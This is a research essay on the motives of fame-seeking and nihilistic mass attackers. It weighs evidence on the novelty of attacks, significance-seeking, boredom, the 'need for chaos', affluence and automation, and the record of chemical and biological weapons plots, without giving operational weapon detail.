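It is harder to judge whether fame-seekers are trying to kill more people, because few attackers say how many they hope to kill. The deadliest attacks have become deadlier. The attacks in Orlando in 2016 and Las Vegas in 2017 killed 49 and 60 people, each a record for an American mass shooting, and both are on Succar and colleagues' list. The case for a fame motive in Las Vegas is weak, however, as it rests partly on what the attacker's brother believed. Lankford and Silver calculated that the average number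 of deaths in a public mass shooting rose from 6.2 before 2010 to 9.1 afterwards. The median stayed at five, so the average rose because of a few much deadlier attacks.

Better weapons could explain part of this. Peterson and colleagues report in their review that the share of mass shootings involving assault weapons rose from 19 per cent in the 1990s and 2000s to 59 per cent in the 2020s. Lankford and Silver think motive and weapons are linked, because someone who wants a high death toll will look for a more powerful gun. They found that among the 34 deadliest attacks, those by people influenced by a previous attacker killed 48 per cent more victims on average.

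At least some fame-seekers wanted to kill many more people than they did. The Colorado pair hoped to kill 250 people and killed 13. A 14-year-old who attacked a South Carolina school in 2016 wrote that he would probably kill 50 or 60 people, or perhaps 150 with luck, and he killed his father and one child. These boasts are not good evidence of what the attackers would have done with a more destructive weapon.

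### Why novelty matters

Succar and colleagues tested the prediction about new ways to get attention, using 189 American mass shootings from 1966 to 2021. They sorted each attack by location (nine types, such as workplaces and houses of worship) and by target group (four types, such as people the attacker knew). Then they calculated how unexpected each choice was, given all earlier shootings.

The measure, surprisal, comes from information theory. If p is the estimated probability of a choice, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so rarer choices score higher. The researchers estimated p from the share of earlier attacks of the same type, after adding one imaginary case to every type so that no probability was zero. Suppose there had been 90 earlier shootings, 30 of them at workplaces and none at a house of worship. With nine types of location, another workplace attack has a probability of 31/99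 and a surprisal of about 1.7 bits, while a first attack on a house of worship has a probability of 1/99 and a surprisal of about 6.6 bits.

Fame-seekers' attacks scored significantly higher for surprise than other attackers' did, on both location and target. NYU Tandon's *Fame-seeking mass shooters more likely to plan ‘surprise’ attacks* describes them as about three times more surprising. The team measured fame by the median number of daily visits to Wikipedia pages about each attack or attacker. More surprising attacks were more famous, even after the researchers controlled for the numbers killed and injured. Surprise had no detectable relationship with the number of victims or the number of guns fame-seekers brought.

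Schools may explain much of this result. About a dozen of the 27 fame-seeking shootings took place at a school or college, compared with 13 per cent of shootings in the 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues. Attacks on schools are rare in the data, so they score as surprising, even when the attacker is a teenager copying the Colorado attack as closely as he can. The comparison between fame-seekers and others did not adjust for age, and people may look up school shootings more often because children died. Wikipedia data were also available for only 77 of the 189 attacks.

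The researchers went further in an interview with Nautilus and suggested that fame-seekers don't aim for a high death count. That doesn't follow from their results, because an attacker can want both novelty and a high death toll, and Lankford and Silver quote several who plainly wanted to break records. The narrower finding is more believable, and it agrees with what the Connecticut attacker wrote online about why some shootings had received more attention than others. Fame-seekers can gain from doing something new as well as from killing more people.

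If a new kind of target brings fame at any given death toll, a new kind of weapon probably would too, although Succar and colleagues measured the novelty of places and victims, not weapons. A chemical or biological attack by a lone teenager would be news around the world even if it killed nobody. A fame-seeker might therefore be content with a crude attempt, and would want people left alive to remember it, whereas someone who wanted a plague to end humanity would need it to work extremely well.

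An attacker can choose a new place with almost no effort, whereas a new weapon could take months of work and then fail. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* attributes part of the appeal of shootings to the nearly guaranteed attention they bring for little effort, money or practice. Lankford and Silver counted 23 public shootings in the United States between September 2001 and August 2019 that killed at least eight people, but only one vehicle attack and no bombings or hijackings that did, despite dozens of attempts. AI would have to make another method much easier and more reliable than bombs have been for an American fame-seeker to choose it over guns.

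## Do boredom and a lack of meaning lead to violence?

Boredom can make people a little crueller, at least in a laboratory, and people who feel they have lost status are somewhat more open to violence. There is much less evidence that either leads anyone to kill strangers. Surveys suggest that millions of people have destructive wishes, but almost none of them ever attack anyone, so something else must distinguish the few who do.

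Boredom, a lack of meaning and a feeling of insignificance are easily confused. A bored person wants something to do and can't find it. Someone who lacks meaning doubts that anything is worth doing. Someone who feels insignificant thinks other people don't value him, which probably hurts because he cares a lot about their opinion.

### Significance quest theory

The best-known psychological account of violence as a way to matter comes from Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland. It starts from a need for "significance", which *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines as having social worth, or mattering to the people whose respect one wants. Kruglanski and his colleagues think everyone has this need, some much more strongly than others.

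The need affects behaviour only after something activates it. The trigger can be a loss, such as failure, rejection or humiliation, or a chance to gain, such as an opportunity to become a hero. If the need then outweighs a person's other concerns, he looks for a way to satisfy it. He learns which acts would satisfy it from a narrative, meaning a shared story about what deserves respect. His network, meaning the people whose opinion he cares about, endorses the narrative and rewards those who live up to it. On this account, people turn to violence when their narrative presents it as admirable and their network agrees.

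The same need can therefore lead to very different behaviour. In an experiment with Dutch adults, Kruglanski and others frustrated some participants' goals and then asked about volunteering to help refugees. The frustrated participants were the most willing to volunteer, provided that their friends and family valued volunteering. In an American experiment, participants read that other college-educated Americans either supported or opposed military intervention in Syria. Frustration moved them towards whichever view they had read. An older theory, that frustration simply causes aggression, would not have predicted either result. But both experiments measured what people said, and neither gave anyone a chance to hurt somebody.

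Katarzyna Jasko and colleagues studied people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had failed at work, experienced rejection or suffered abuse were more likely to have used violence. Everyone in the study had an ideology, so ideology alone can't explain the difference. But for the same reason, we can learn little from the study about people who have no cause.

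The wider evidence is mixed. A systematic review, *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, covers 84 quantitative studies, with 74 findings that support the theory and 29 that contradict it. The link between losing significance and becoming extreme is among the weaker ones, although most accounts of radicalisation begin with that loss. Researchers have more consistently found that people who seek significance, or who accept a radical narrative, hold more extreme views. The true balance may be less favourable to the theory, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

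### Attackers with almost no narrative

*Meaning Through Its Opposite* (Gill, 2025) applies the theory to 764 and related groups. The network clearly rewards its members, who gain status from the abuse they can prove. There is much less of a narrative. Some members borrow imagery from the Order of Nine Angles, an occult group that expects moral transgression to bring down society, but few seem to study its doctrine. Gill accepts that the lack of a substantial belief system complicates the analysis.

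A simple narrative may be enough if it only has to identify which acts earn respect. In the true crime community, the narrative is that earlier school attackers are impressive and a higher death toll is better. It doesn't need to explain what is wrong with society. Ellenberg (2025), in a doctoral dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, argues that narrative and network can't be separated in practice. That seems right for a group whose main shared belief is about whom to admire.

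Narratives are one of the better-supported parts of the theory. If they matter as much as the review suggests, people with hardly any narrative should be less likely to turn violent than people with a full ideology. This would fit the small number of attackers with hardly any narrative. A strong network might make up for a weak narrative, but the link between network and extremism is among the links with mixed support.

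*Bringing the Meaning Back In*, a master's thesis by the US Army officer Nicholas Dubaz (2016), makes the bolder claim that for some terrorists the struggle is its own reward, and that they may construct the political justification afterwards. Its case studies are the Russian anarchists, the Basque nationalists, the European New Left and the Islamic State. All of these had a cause, so they are evidence that people with a cause may also want meaning, but not that people without a cause will kill for meaning.

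### What would count against the theory?

Almost any motive can be redescribed as a wish to matter. Kruglanski and colleagues include the needs for competence, belonging and status, and even the fear of death, in the need for significance. On this view, an attacker who wants fame is trying to gain significance, one who wants revenge is trying to restore it, and one who wants to die may have given up on finding any. A humiliating year counts as a loss of significance and a successful one as an opportunity to gain it, so after an attack an investigator could find one or the other in nearly anybody's life.

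Researchers can test the theory if they measure the need before anyone acts. Kruglanski's group has a six-item questionnaire for this, with statements such as "I wish I could be more respected". Evidence over several years that high scorers in a large group were no more violent than equally isolated and suicidal low scorers would count heavily against the theory. So would evidence that a programme gave violent people work and respect without changing what they wanted to do.

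Attackers who made sure nobody ever learned what they had done would also be hard to explain. A defender of the theory could say that they were performing for an imaginary audience, but that would make the theory almost untestable.

### What boredom does in experiments

The best evidence on boredom comes from nine studies in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020), which defines sadism as harming others for pleasure. Among 1,780 people who answered questionnaires, those who were often bored reported more sadistic tendencies. Studies of online trolling, military service, parenting and sadistic fantasies found the same pattern in another 1,740 people. These results can't show whether boredom causes cruelty, so the researchers also ran experiments with 4,097 people.

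*People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes an experiment in which 129 people handed over their phones and watched either a 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Each was given three maggots, in cups labelled with names, and a modified coffee grinder. The researchers told them they could shred the maggots if they wished, but the grinder did not actually harm them. Thirteen people used it, and 12 of those had watched the waterfall. If the two groups were about the same size, that is 18 per cent of the bored participants and under 2 per cent of the others. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries. More than 80 per cent of the bored participants left the maggots alone.

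In later experiments, people watched a dull or an interesting video online and could change a payment that they believed another participant would receive. When they could raise or cut the payment, boredom led to more cuts only among people who scored high on sadism. When they could only cut it, boredom led to more cuts among everyone, including people with the lowest sadism scores. The last study suggested that bored participants were looking for novelty and excitement.

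So boredom made ordinary people crueller only when they had nothing else to do. Few people outside a prison or a laboratory are in that position, and a bored teenager with a phone has plenty of alternatives. The harms were also small and immediate, and causing them carried no risk. Boredom could well help to explain why someone joins in tormenting a stranger online, but it is a poor explanation for an attack that takes months to prepare, because much of the preparation is dull and there are easier ways to get a thrill.

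The follow-up *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,038 students aged 10 to 18, closer in age to many school attackers. It used classmates' reports as well as the students' own, which makes its results more believable than self-reports alone. It found a correlation of 0.36 between being bored at school and sadistic actions there. That means boredom accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation, and some of that may be due to other factors, since students who are failing or friendless are probably also more bored.

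### The Need for Chaos

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) studied why some people spread damaging rumors about politicians of every party. They proposed a state of mind called the Need for Chaos, a desire to gain a new beginning by destroying the established order. To measure it, they asked people to rate their agreement with each of seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including "I think society should be burned to the ground".

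In eight American surveys with 10,921 participants, people with higher scores were more willing to share hostile rumours, even about the party they supported. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a willingness to share about ten percentage points higher. Scores were highest among people who combined a drive for status with a feeling that society had pushed them aside, and personal loss of status mattered more than a loss by their group. This looks like frustrated ambition rather than nihilism, since someone who believed that nothing mattered would have less reason to mind losing status.

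In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in four countries to respond to seven statements, then statistically grouped them by their patterns of answers. Most people rejected nearly all the statements. A "High Chaos" group averaged about 6 out of 7 on every statement, while a group of "Rebuilders" were more favourable to tearing down institutions than to destruction for its own sake.

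| Country | Survey company | High Chaos | Rebuilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | YouGov | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | YouGov | 3% | 13% |
| Canada | Research Now-SSI | 10% | 8% |
| Australia | Research Now-SSI | 8% | 11% |

The difference may have more to do with the survey company than the country. Both high figures come from the same company's respondents, and there is no obvious reason why Canada would have three times as many people who want destruction as Britain.

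Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* (2025) adds the American groups together and reports that about 15 per cent of the population desires chaos. This is an exaggeration, because the Rebuilders make up two-thirds of that total and their average answer on burning society to the ground was 3.9, just below the neutral point of 4.

One of the seven statements is about boredom: "I need chaos around me – it is too boring if nothing is going on." The High Chaos group averaged 6.0 on it, and the people who rejected most of the statements averaged 1.4. But the High Chaos group answered the other six statements in much the same way, so this isn't evidence that boredom has a special role.

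*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) tested 817 German speakers. Need for Chaos scores correlated at 0.48 with justifying political violence, 0.35 with willingness to use illegal or violent means for one's group, and 0.29 with misanthropy. These correlations are fairly large for this kind of research. However, the most common answer to each of the scale's seven statements was "strongly disagree", so the correlations mostly reflect differences between people who reject destruction completely and people who reject it a little less firmly. Also, one of the items on justifying violence concerns using force to stop a bad government, which many peaceful people would accept.

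### From attitudes to acts

Moshagen and colleagues have published the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire on the "dark factor", a general tendency behind traits such as sadism and psychopathy. Almost 17 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them.

Because the statement refers to "some people", a respondent might be thinking of an abusive parent, a former boss or a dictator. In the same data, about 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least 5 per cent of respondents wanted to make somebody suffer but did not deny that doing it would make them very uncomfortable. That sounds more like a grudge than a wish to hurt people at random. The statements about natural disasters and burning society are closer to what a nihilistic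 attacker might think, and far fewer people agree with them.

Even 5 per cent of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is about 13 million people. The true crime community produces around ten visible attacks or plots a year, most of them involving people too young to appear in a survey of adults. If there were 100 attackers a year, all from the High Chaos group, they would still be fewer than one in 100,000 of its members.

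Careless and joking answers could account for a good part of the 13 million, because they can inflate estimates of rare attitudes the most. If 3% of respondents agreed with every statement, to finish quickly or as a joke, they would make up more than half of the American High Chaos group and all of the British one, but less than a fifth of those who said they would like to make some people suffer.

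There is some evidence that not all high scores on the chaos scale reflect people's real views. In the American sample, High Chaos respondents were more likely than others to say that immigration should stop, that the death penalty is never justified, that they would work for a party or candidate, and that they would join an illegal protest. They may really hold this unusual set of opinions, or they may just tend to tick high numbers. Arceneaux also told Science News about preliminary surveys in which people who felt low in status and people who felt high in status both scored higher on the scale. He thinks the second group fears losing its advantages, but a habit of ticking high numbers would produce the same result. Petersen and colleagues found that high scorers share rumours partly to amuse their friends, so some of them probably answer questionnaires for amusement too.

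Petersen and colleagues did check for people who agree with everything, by adding two statements in favour of order, and the spread of scores hardly changed. In the German version, those two statements had little to do with the other seven, so the check may be weaker than it looks. Bertrams and Krispenz removed only eight people, about 1 per cent, for failing an attention check or admitting that they hadn't taken part seriously, but an attention check does not catch someone who reads the question carefully and then answers as a joke.

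Suppose a million of the 13 million Americans mean what they say. If they don't act because they lack the skill, AI could enable many of them to attack. But an American adult who wants to kill strangers can usually get a gun and needs little skill to use it, so a lack of ability can't be what stops most of them. More likely reasons are fear of death or prison, attachment to other people, laziness and a dislike of seeing someone bleed. AI would leave most of these in place. The exception is squeamishness, because a weapon that worked at a distance would spare the attacker the sight of his victims. The pay-cutting experiments suggest that people can be casually unkind to a stranger they never see, although cutting someone's pay is far less serious than murder.

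### Is emptiness a symptom?

Suicidality, trauma and isolation could be the main causes of the violence. On this view, a person who has suffered abuse or rejection becomes depressed and angry, stops caring whether he lives, and comes to see everything as pointless. His nihilism then describes how he feels. This would fit with most American public shooters being suicidal, and with the bullying and violence at home in the histories of attackers from the true crime community.

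Much of the evidence for significance quest theory fits this explanation equally well. Kruglanski would count the failures, rejection and abuse that Jasko and colleagues found among violent offenders as losses of significance, but they are also common causes of depression and rage. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare attackers with people who had similar histories and were just as suicidal, and see whether the attackers had felt emptier or more insignificant before the attack. Interviews after an attack are not good enough, because by then the attacker has a reason to present his misery as a philosophy.

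The boredom experiments are some evidence against the claim that emptiness is only ever a symptom. The researchers assigned people to watch the dull film, so the extra cruelty could not have come from their childhoods. But being bored for 20 minutes is very different from finding life meaningless for years, and the experiments provide little evidence about the latter.

Suicidality, like emptiness, is far too common to explain attacks by itself. Millions of people are suicidal at some point and hurt nobody else. Kruglanski and colleagues expect suicide to be one result when a person can see no way to matter. An audience may turn a few of these people towards murder. The Alaska school attacker of 1997 was already willing to die, and his friend's remark about fame gave him a reason to kill other people as well. Online communities that celebrate killers now offer the same reason to anyone who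 finds them, including people who are neither bored nor nihilists.

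## Does affluence produce more such attackers?

Affluence probably doesn't increase the number of such attackers by much, and possibly not at all. Most research on income and political violence concerns terrorists with a cause, and the best of it finds that attacks become rarer once a place is rich. Nobody seems to have run the same analysis for attackers without a cause. The idea that wealth produces them rests mainly on indirect evidence, such as people in rich countries reporting less meaning in their lives.

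The claim that affluence produces more such attackers could mean that they come from comfortable homes, that rich countries have more of them than poor countries, or that automation will create more of them by eliminating jobs even as incomes rise. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, rich countries could have more attackers even if all those attackers were poor. Today's rich countries also got rich without running out of jobs, so comparing them with poor countries may not show what automation would do.

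### Are the attackers themselves well off?

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found little evidence linking poverty to terrorism, although many politicians had blamed poverty after the attacks of September 2001. They compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, with other Lebanese of similar ages. About 28 per cent of the fighters had been poor, against 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had reached secondary school, against 38 per cent. The poverty figure is uncertain because the researchers could determine the circumstances of only 50 fighters. But Palestinian suicide bombers were also less likely to be poor than other Palestinians, and the 27 members of a Jewish underground that attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s included engineers, teachers and a combat pilot.

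Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism resembles a violent form of politics, which attracts educated people who have time to care about it. Organisations can also pick the most capable volunteers. A Hamas leader told an interviewer that his biggest problem was the "hordes of young men" asking to go on suicide missions.

Neither explanation applies to a lone attacker without a cause, who isn't taking part in politics and wasn't selected by anyone. So the finding that terrorists aren't especially poor gives little reason to expect nihilistic attackers to be well off. People who kill themselves may be a better comparison, since so many mass shooters are suicidal. According to Krueger and Malečková, people who kill themselves tend to be older and poorer than the general population, unlike suicide bombers.

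The main American source on mass shooters is a database kept by the Violence Project, a research group. The group's *Methodology* limits the database to shootings that killed at least four people in a public place, and excludes gang violence. The US National Institute of Justice says the researchers coded more than 160 variables, including employment trouble.

The known backgrounds of mass shooters don't suggest easy lives. Voice of America reports that 51 per cent had employment troubles, 65 per cent had a criminal record and 42 per cent had a history of trauma. Employment troubles don't necessarily mean poverty, since a well-paid engineer can lose his job too. They can also result from the person's own behaviour, as employers tend to dismiss people who frighten their colleagues.

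Education gives a similar impression. According to VOA, nearly a third of mass shooters had a high school education or less, 27 per cent had some college or trade school, 7 per cent had a bachelor's degree and 6 per cent had a graduate degree. These categories cover a little over 70 per cent of the shooters. About 18 per cent of that group had a bachelor's or graduate degree, compared with more than a third of American adults today. The real gap is smaller than this suggests, because some of the attackers were too young to have finished college and degrees used to be rarer.

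These figures also mix very different people. A 45-year-old man who shoots his former colleagues after losing his job counts the same as a 17-year-old boy who shoots his classmates to become famous. The boy may never have had a job, so his parents' income would be more informative than his employment status. A good test would compare the family incomes of fame-seekers with those of their classmates, but no such comparison seems to exist.

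### Do rich countries have more attackers?

Krueger and Malečková also counted the international terrorist attacks that people from each of 148 countries carried out between 1997 and 2002. Relative to population, the poorest quarter of countries produced about twice as many attacks as the richest quarter. The difference disappeared once the researchers took civil liberties into account. At a given level of income, countries with strong civil liberties produced about a fifth as many attacks as countries with weak ones.

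International attacks are a small part of terrorism. One database recorded 240 in 2003, compared with 1,536 domestic attacks. To cover both kinds, *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2004) used a ratings company's estimates of total terrorist risk in 186 countries. A country with twice the income of another had a risk rating about 11 per cent lower, but this link was no longer detectable after Abadie accounted for political freedom, language divisions and geography. The ratings are guesses made for investors, not counts of attacks, and the raters may have assumed that poor countries are dangerous. That would have exaggerated the link with poverty, yet Abadie still found none after these adjustments.

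Both studies mainly looked for a steady rise or fall with income. Enders, Hoover and Sandler (2014), in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism*, argued that this approach misses a peak at middle incomes. They ranked countries from poorest to richest and calculated each group's share of attacks that killed or injured someone. Before 1993, countries between the 51st and 70th percentiles had 38 per cent of the domestic attacks. After 1993, those between the 20th and 50th percentiles had about 65 per cent, and the richest 40 per cent of countries had a tenth.

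They think the hump exists because people in very poor countries can't afford a long terrorist campaign, while rich states can crush terrorist groups and their citizens have more to lose by joining one. They think it moved because left-wing groups in fairly wealthy countries declined, and religious and separatist groups in poorer countries became more active.

Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann (2021), in *Income and Terrorism*, found a similar hump in more detailed data, covering 1,527 regions of 75 countries between 1970 and 2014. Attacks became more common as a region's income rose to about $12,800 per person in 2005 prices, then less common as it rose further. Their main analysis compares each region with itself at different income levels, so lasting differences in terrain, religion or history can't produce the result. The estimate comes from the 863 regions that had at least one attack,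 because the number of attacks never changes in the others.

The peak also differed by ideology:

| Attackers' ideology | Income per head at which attacks peak |
|---|---|
| Religious, not Islamist | $5,405 |
| Islamist | $5,827 |
| Separatist | $7,781 |
| Left-wing | $7,910 |
| Right-wing | $9,302 |

Jetter and colleagues give no separate estimate for attackers without an ideology. All five peaks are below $12,800, but this does not show that attacks with no known ideology peak at a higher income. The peaks for domestic and international attacks are also both below $10,000, even though those two categories together include every attack. The exact peak evidently depends a good deal on which regions are in the calculation.

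Every rich country passed $12,800 a head decades ago, so if attackers without a cause followed the same pattern as terrorists, further growth would make them rarer. But the usual explanations for the decline in terrorism don't fit these attackers very well. A teenager with a gun doesn't need to fund a campaign and has no group for the police to break up, and the prospect of a good career won't deter someone who expects to die that day. The research on terrorism therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that affluence produces more of these attackers.

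Ordinary violence is more common in poorer countries. *Violence as a public health problem*, which covers 169 countries, reports that 9.1 per cent of people in low- and middle-income countries said someone had assaulted them in the past year, compared with 4.1 per cent in high-income countries. Homicide rates were also generally higher in poorer countries. If affluence produces nihilistic attackers, it must increase a very rare kind of violence while the common kinds fall, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

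By one estimate, the United States has 73 per cent of the public mass shootings in developed countries. It has between 25 and 30 per cent of their population, so its rate per person is roughly six to eight times the rate in the others. These are all rich countries, so affluence can't explain most of the difference.

### Inequality in the United States

Being poorer than the people nearby may matter more than being rich or poor in absolute terms. Kwon and Cabrera (2019), in *Income inequality and mass shootings in the United States*, followed 3,144 counties from 1990 to 2015. Counties where inequality grew by one standard deviation had 43 per cent more mass shootings, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 66 per cent. Their summary describes this as 0.43 more shootings, which is easy to misread as 0.43 extra shootings in every county, or more than 1,300 in total.

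The closest thing to direct evidence for the affluence claim is an earlier analysis of the same counties, *Income Inequality, Household Income, and Mass Shooting in the United States* (Cabrera and Kwon, 2018). It found that inequality and household income each predicted mass shootings, and did so more strongly together. This fits the theory of relative deprivation, which is that people suffer from having less than those around them. A lonely or failing teenager might feel worse in a prosperous suburb than in a town where everyone is struggling.

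Both studies count too broadly, including shootings that injured three or more people, whether or not anybody died. Their counts probably take in many fights, gang shootings and family killings, which far outnumber attacks on strangers by people who want to be remembered. Several of America's biggest cities are also among its richest and most unequal places. The 2019 analysis controlled for seven other predictors of crime, but cities differ from the countryside in many more ways. A repeat using only public attacks on strangers would be more useful, but it would have so few cases that it might not find anything.

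### Meaning and suicide in rich places

If affluence produces killers, the usual explanation is that it leaves people without a sense of purpose. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) found some support for the link between affluence and a weaker sense of purpose, using Gallup surveys from 132 countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Oishi and Diener traced part of the difference in purpose to religion, which plays a larger role in poorer countries.

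If religion accounts for much of the difference, wealth may not be the cause. A country could become richer and stay religious, or lose its religion without becoming richer. The United States does not fit the theory well, because it is more religious than most rich countries yet has far more mass shootings than any of them.

Mary Daly and colleagues (2011) found something similar for suicide. American states whose residents were more satisfied with their lives tended to have higher suicide rates, even after the researchers accounted for differences in who lived there. They suggested that unhappy people feel worse when the people around them are happy. That effect concerns contentment more than money, but it resembles the resentment of many attackers, who usually complain in their writings that other people have friends, girlfriends and recognition.

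The inference from more suicide to more murder is much harder to support. If affluence made suicide somewhat more common, the number of attackers might rise in proportion. It might also stay the same, because the number of attackers could easily depend more on an online audience that admires killers than on the number of suicidal people.

Averages for whole countries or states are also a poor guide to what individuals do. Daly found more suicides in happier places, but the people who killed themselves were presumably among the unhappy ones. Similarly, before accounting for civil liberties, Krueger and Malečková found that poor countries produced more terrorists, but the militants they studied were no poorer than their neighbours.

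In the same way, rich countries could have both more people without a sense of purpose and more nihilistic attackers, even if every attacker had a sense of purpose before finding a violent community online.

### What if automation takes away work?

A highly automated society might be rich and still leave many people with nothing to do. Amodei lists mass unemployment and an extreme concentration of wealth among the risks of AI, separately from the risk that people will use it for destruction. Under the affluence argument, the two kinds of risk are connected because AI would both create more would-be killers and make them more capable. But Amodei suggested in an earlier essay that AI could bring enormous advances in "work and meaning", so he does not treat emptier lives as inevitable.

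So far, the evidence on the effects of losing work comes from ordinary unemployment. Krueger and Malečková review several studies of hate crimes, which resemble lone attacks more closely than organised terrorism does because the offenders often act on impulse or in small groups. Monthly hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995 were unrelated to the unemployment rate. Violence against foreigners in 543 German counties in the early 1990s was also unrelated to unemployment, once the researchers separated the former East from the West. Losing work therefore does not seem to produce much hatred of strangers, at least when job losses are of the usual size and most people expect to find another job.

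Automation could be worse than a recession because the jobs might never come back, or better if governments used the new wealth to support people who lost their jobs. Unemployment normally brings debt and a loss of status as well as empty days, so studies of it can't isolate the effect of empty days. Retired people and heirs have an income without a job, and few of them shoot strangers, but retired people are old and have had a career, and heirs have high status.

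Age is another reason for doubt. The attackers in the true crime community are mostly teenagers, who have no career to lose, so automation would affect them mainly by changing what they expect from the future. A boy who believes that nobody will ever need him might look for another way to matter, as significance quest theory would predict. But he might find one in sport, games, religion or a girlfriend, as most bored teenagers already do.

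People who lose their work to machines also have somebody to blame. They may lose the respect their skills earned them as well as their pay, and Petersen and colleagues found that a personal loss of status went with a greater appetite for chaos. When no single person decided to replace them, they may turn their anger on whoever is visible, such as a technology executive or a local politician who approved a data centre.

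There are early signs of this kind of violence. In April 2026, a young man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, after writing that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. That same week, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Neither case shows that losing a job leads to violence, because the first suspect wrote about extinction and the note was about data centres. But in both cases the target represented something the attacker opposed. Automation may well cause more violence of that sort, and it would be a mistake to count it as nihilism. The weavers and knitters who smashed machines in England in 1811 were angry about their livelihoods and did not want to kill everyone.

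### The best case for the affluence claim

The claim that affluence produces more such attackers is most plausible in a narrow form. Most people in rich societies are safe and fed, so they worry more about whether they matter. Many people once found an answer in religion, and many now find one in work. A small number have neither, but do have plenty of time, a private room, an internet connection and enough money for a weapon. A few of these find an online community where killing earns respect. If automation removed work as a source of respect, more people would be in this position.

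This version is consistent with most of the contrary evidence, because it does not require attackers to be rich themselves and allows for rich countries having less terrorism and less ordinary murder. It fits the fame-seeking cases Lankford found, all of which were in rich countries. It also has an advantage over explanations based on poverty, which struggle to account for people in comfortable suburbs who want to become famous for killing children.

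But other explanations fit the same facts. Easy access to guns best explains the difference between the United States and other rich countries. Media attention may explain much of the rest, since attackers abroad often model themselves on American killers, and people need an internet connection to join the communities that celebrate these killers. Isolation is more common among attackers than among other people, and it can happen in rich or poor countries. In the American county studies, inequality predicts shootings as well as income does, and a country can become richer without becoming more unequal.

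Better recording in rich countries could also create a false link between wealth and nihilistic attacks. Journalists and police there investigate an attack on strangers for months and publish what the attacker wrote. In a country at war, a young man who wants to kill people can join a militia, and nobody will classify him as a nihilist. Even common crimes are hard to compare between countries. The 169-country study found that in its poorer group of countries, official assault figures had a correlation of 0.54 with what people said in surveys, but in its richer group the correlation was only 0.16. Counts of nihilistic attackers are likely to be much less comparable, because they depend on judging a motive.

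Trends over time are no more reliable as evidence. In 1933, the American scholar Arthur Raper reported that lynchings in the South had been more common in years when an acre of cotton was worth less, with a correlation of −0.53. Krueger and Malečková describe later research showing that this was a coincidence. Lynchings had been falling for decades while the economy grew, and the correlation disappeared when researchers removed these long trends. Lynchings did not increase during the Great Depression either. National wealth and the number of fame-seeking shooters have both risen since the 1960s, but so have many other things, such as television and internet use, and almost any two of them would correlate.

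### How large could the effect be?

Better data could settle much of this. Researchers would need a list of attacks and serious plots against strangers in many countries, using the same definition everywhere and including knives, vehicles and fire as well as guns. They could then compare countries with similar gun laws and news media but different incomes. They could also compare attackers with their siblings and classmates to see whether family income, isolation or a lack of purpose came before the violence.

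To study automation, researchers could compare towns where machines replaced many workers but those workers kept most of their income with similar towns where they did not. Attacks would be too rare to measure in a few towns, so the researchers would have to count threats, weapons arrests or visits to violent forums. If these rose even where incomes held up, that would be evidence that losing work is dangerous in itself. If they rose only where people became poorer, the problem would be hardship rather than affluence.

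Arithmetic can put a rough limit on how much affluence might increase the number of attackers. Suppose that 10 per cent of people lack a sense of purpose, that they are 10 times as likely as others to become attackers, and that affluence doubles their share of the population to 20 per cent. The number of attackers would rise by about 47 per cent. If people without purpose were only three times as likely to attack, it would rise by about 17 per cent. Even if every attacker came from this group, doubling the group would only double the number of attackers.

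Automation might have a larger effect, because it could reach a larger share of people. If half the population came to lack purpose, the number of attackers would nearly triple on the first assumption, and rise fivefold if every attacker came from this group. These figures are invented, and rest on the assumption that people who lose their purpose through automation become as dangerous as those who lack it now. That is probably too pessimistic, because many of those who lack purpose today are also depressed, isolated or angry for other reasons. But it would be too optimistic if large numbers of purposeless people encouraged one another and so became more dangerous.

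The existing counts can't rule out a moderate effect. If attempts average ten a year, chance alone will produce seven in some years and 13 in others. Researchers comparing one five-year period with the next would need to see a rise from 50 attempts to about 72 to be reasonably confident that it wasn't chance. Attackers also copy one another, which makes the counts vary even more. Affluence could therefore be increasing the number of attackers by a fifth or a third without anyone being able to tell.

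## Have such attackers sought chemical or biological weapons?

Very few attackers without a cause are recorded as having sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But this record is unreliable because the main database leaves out most people who had no ideology. The best-documented case is the teenager who killed three girls in Southport, England, in 2024. He had made a crude toxin at home but used a kitchen knife in the attack.

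### The record of CBRN attacks

The fullest public record is the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and plots by people outside governments. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The latest update, *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025), has 593 events up to 2024. Just under half of them, 284, were attacks or attempted attacks. The rest were mostly plots that the police stopped or the plotters gave up.

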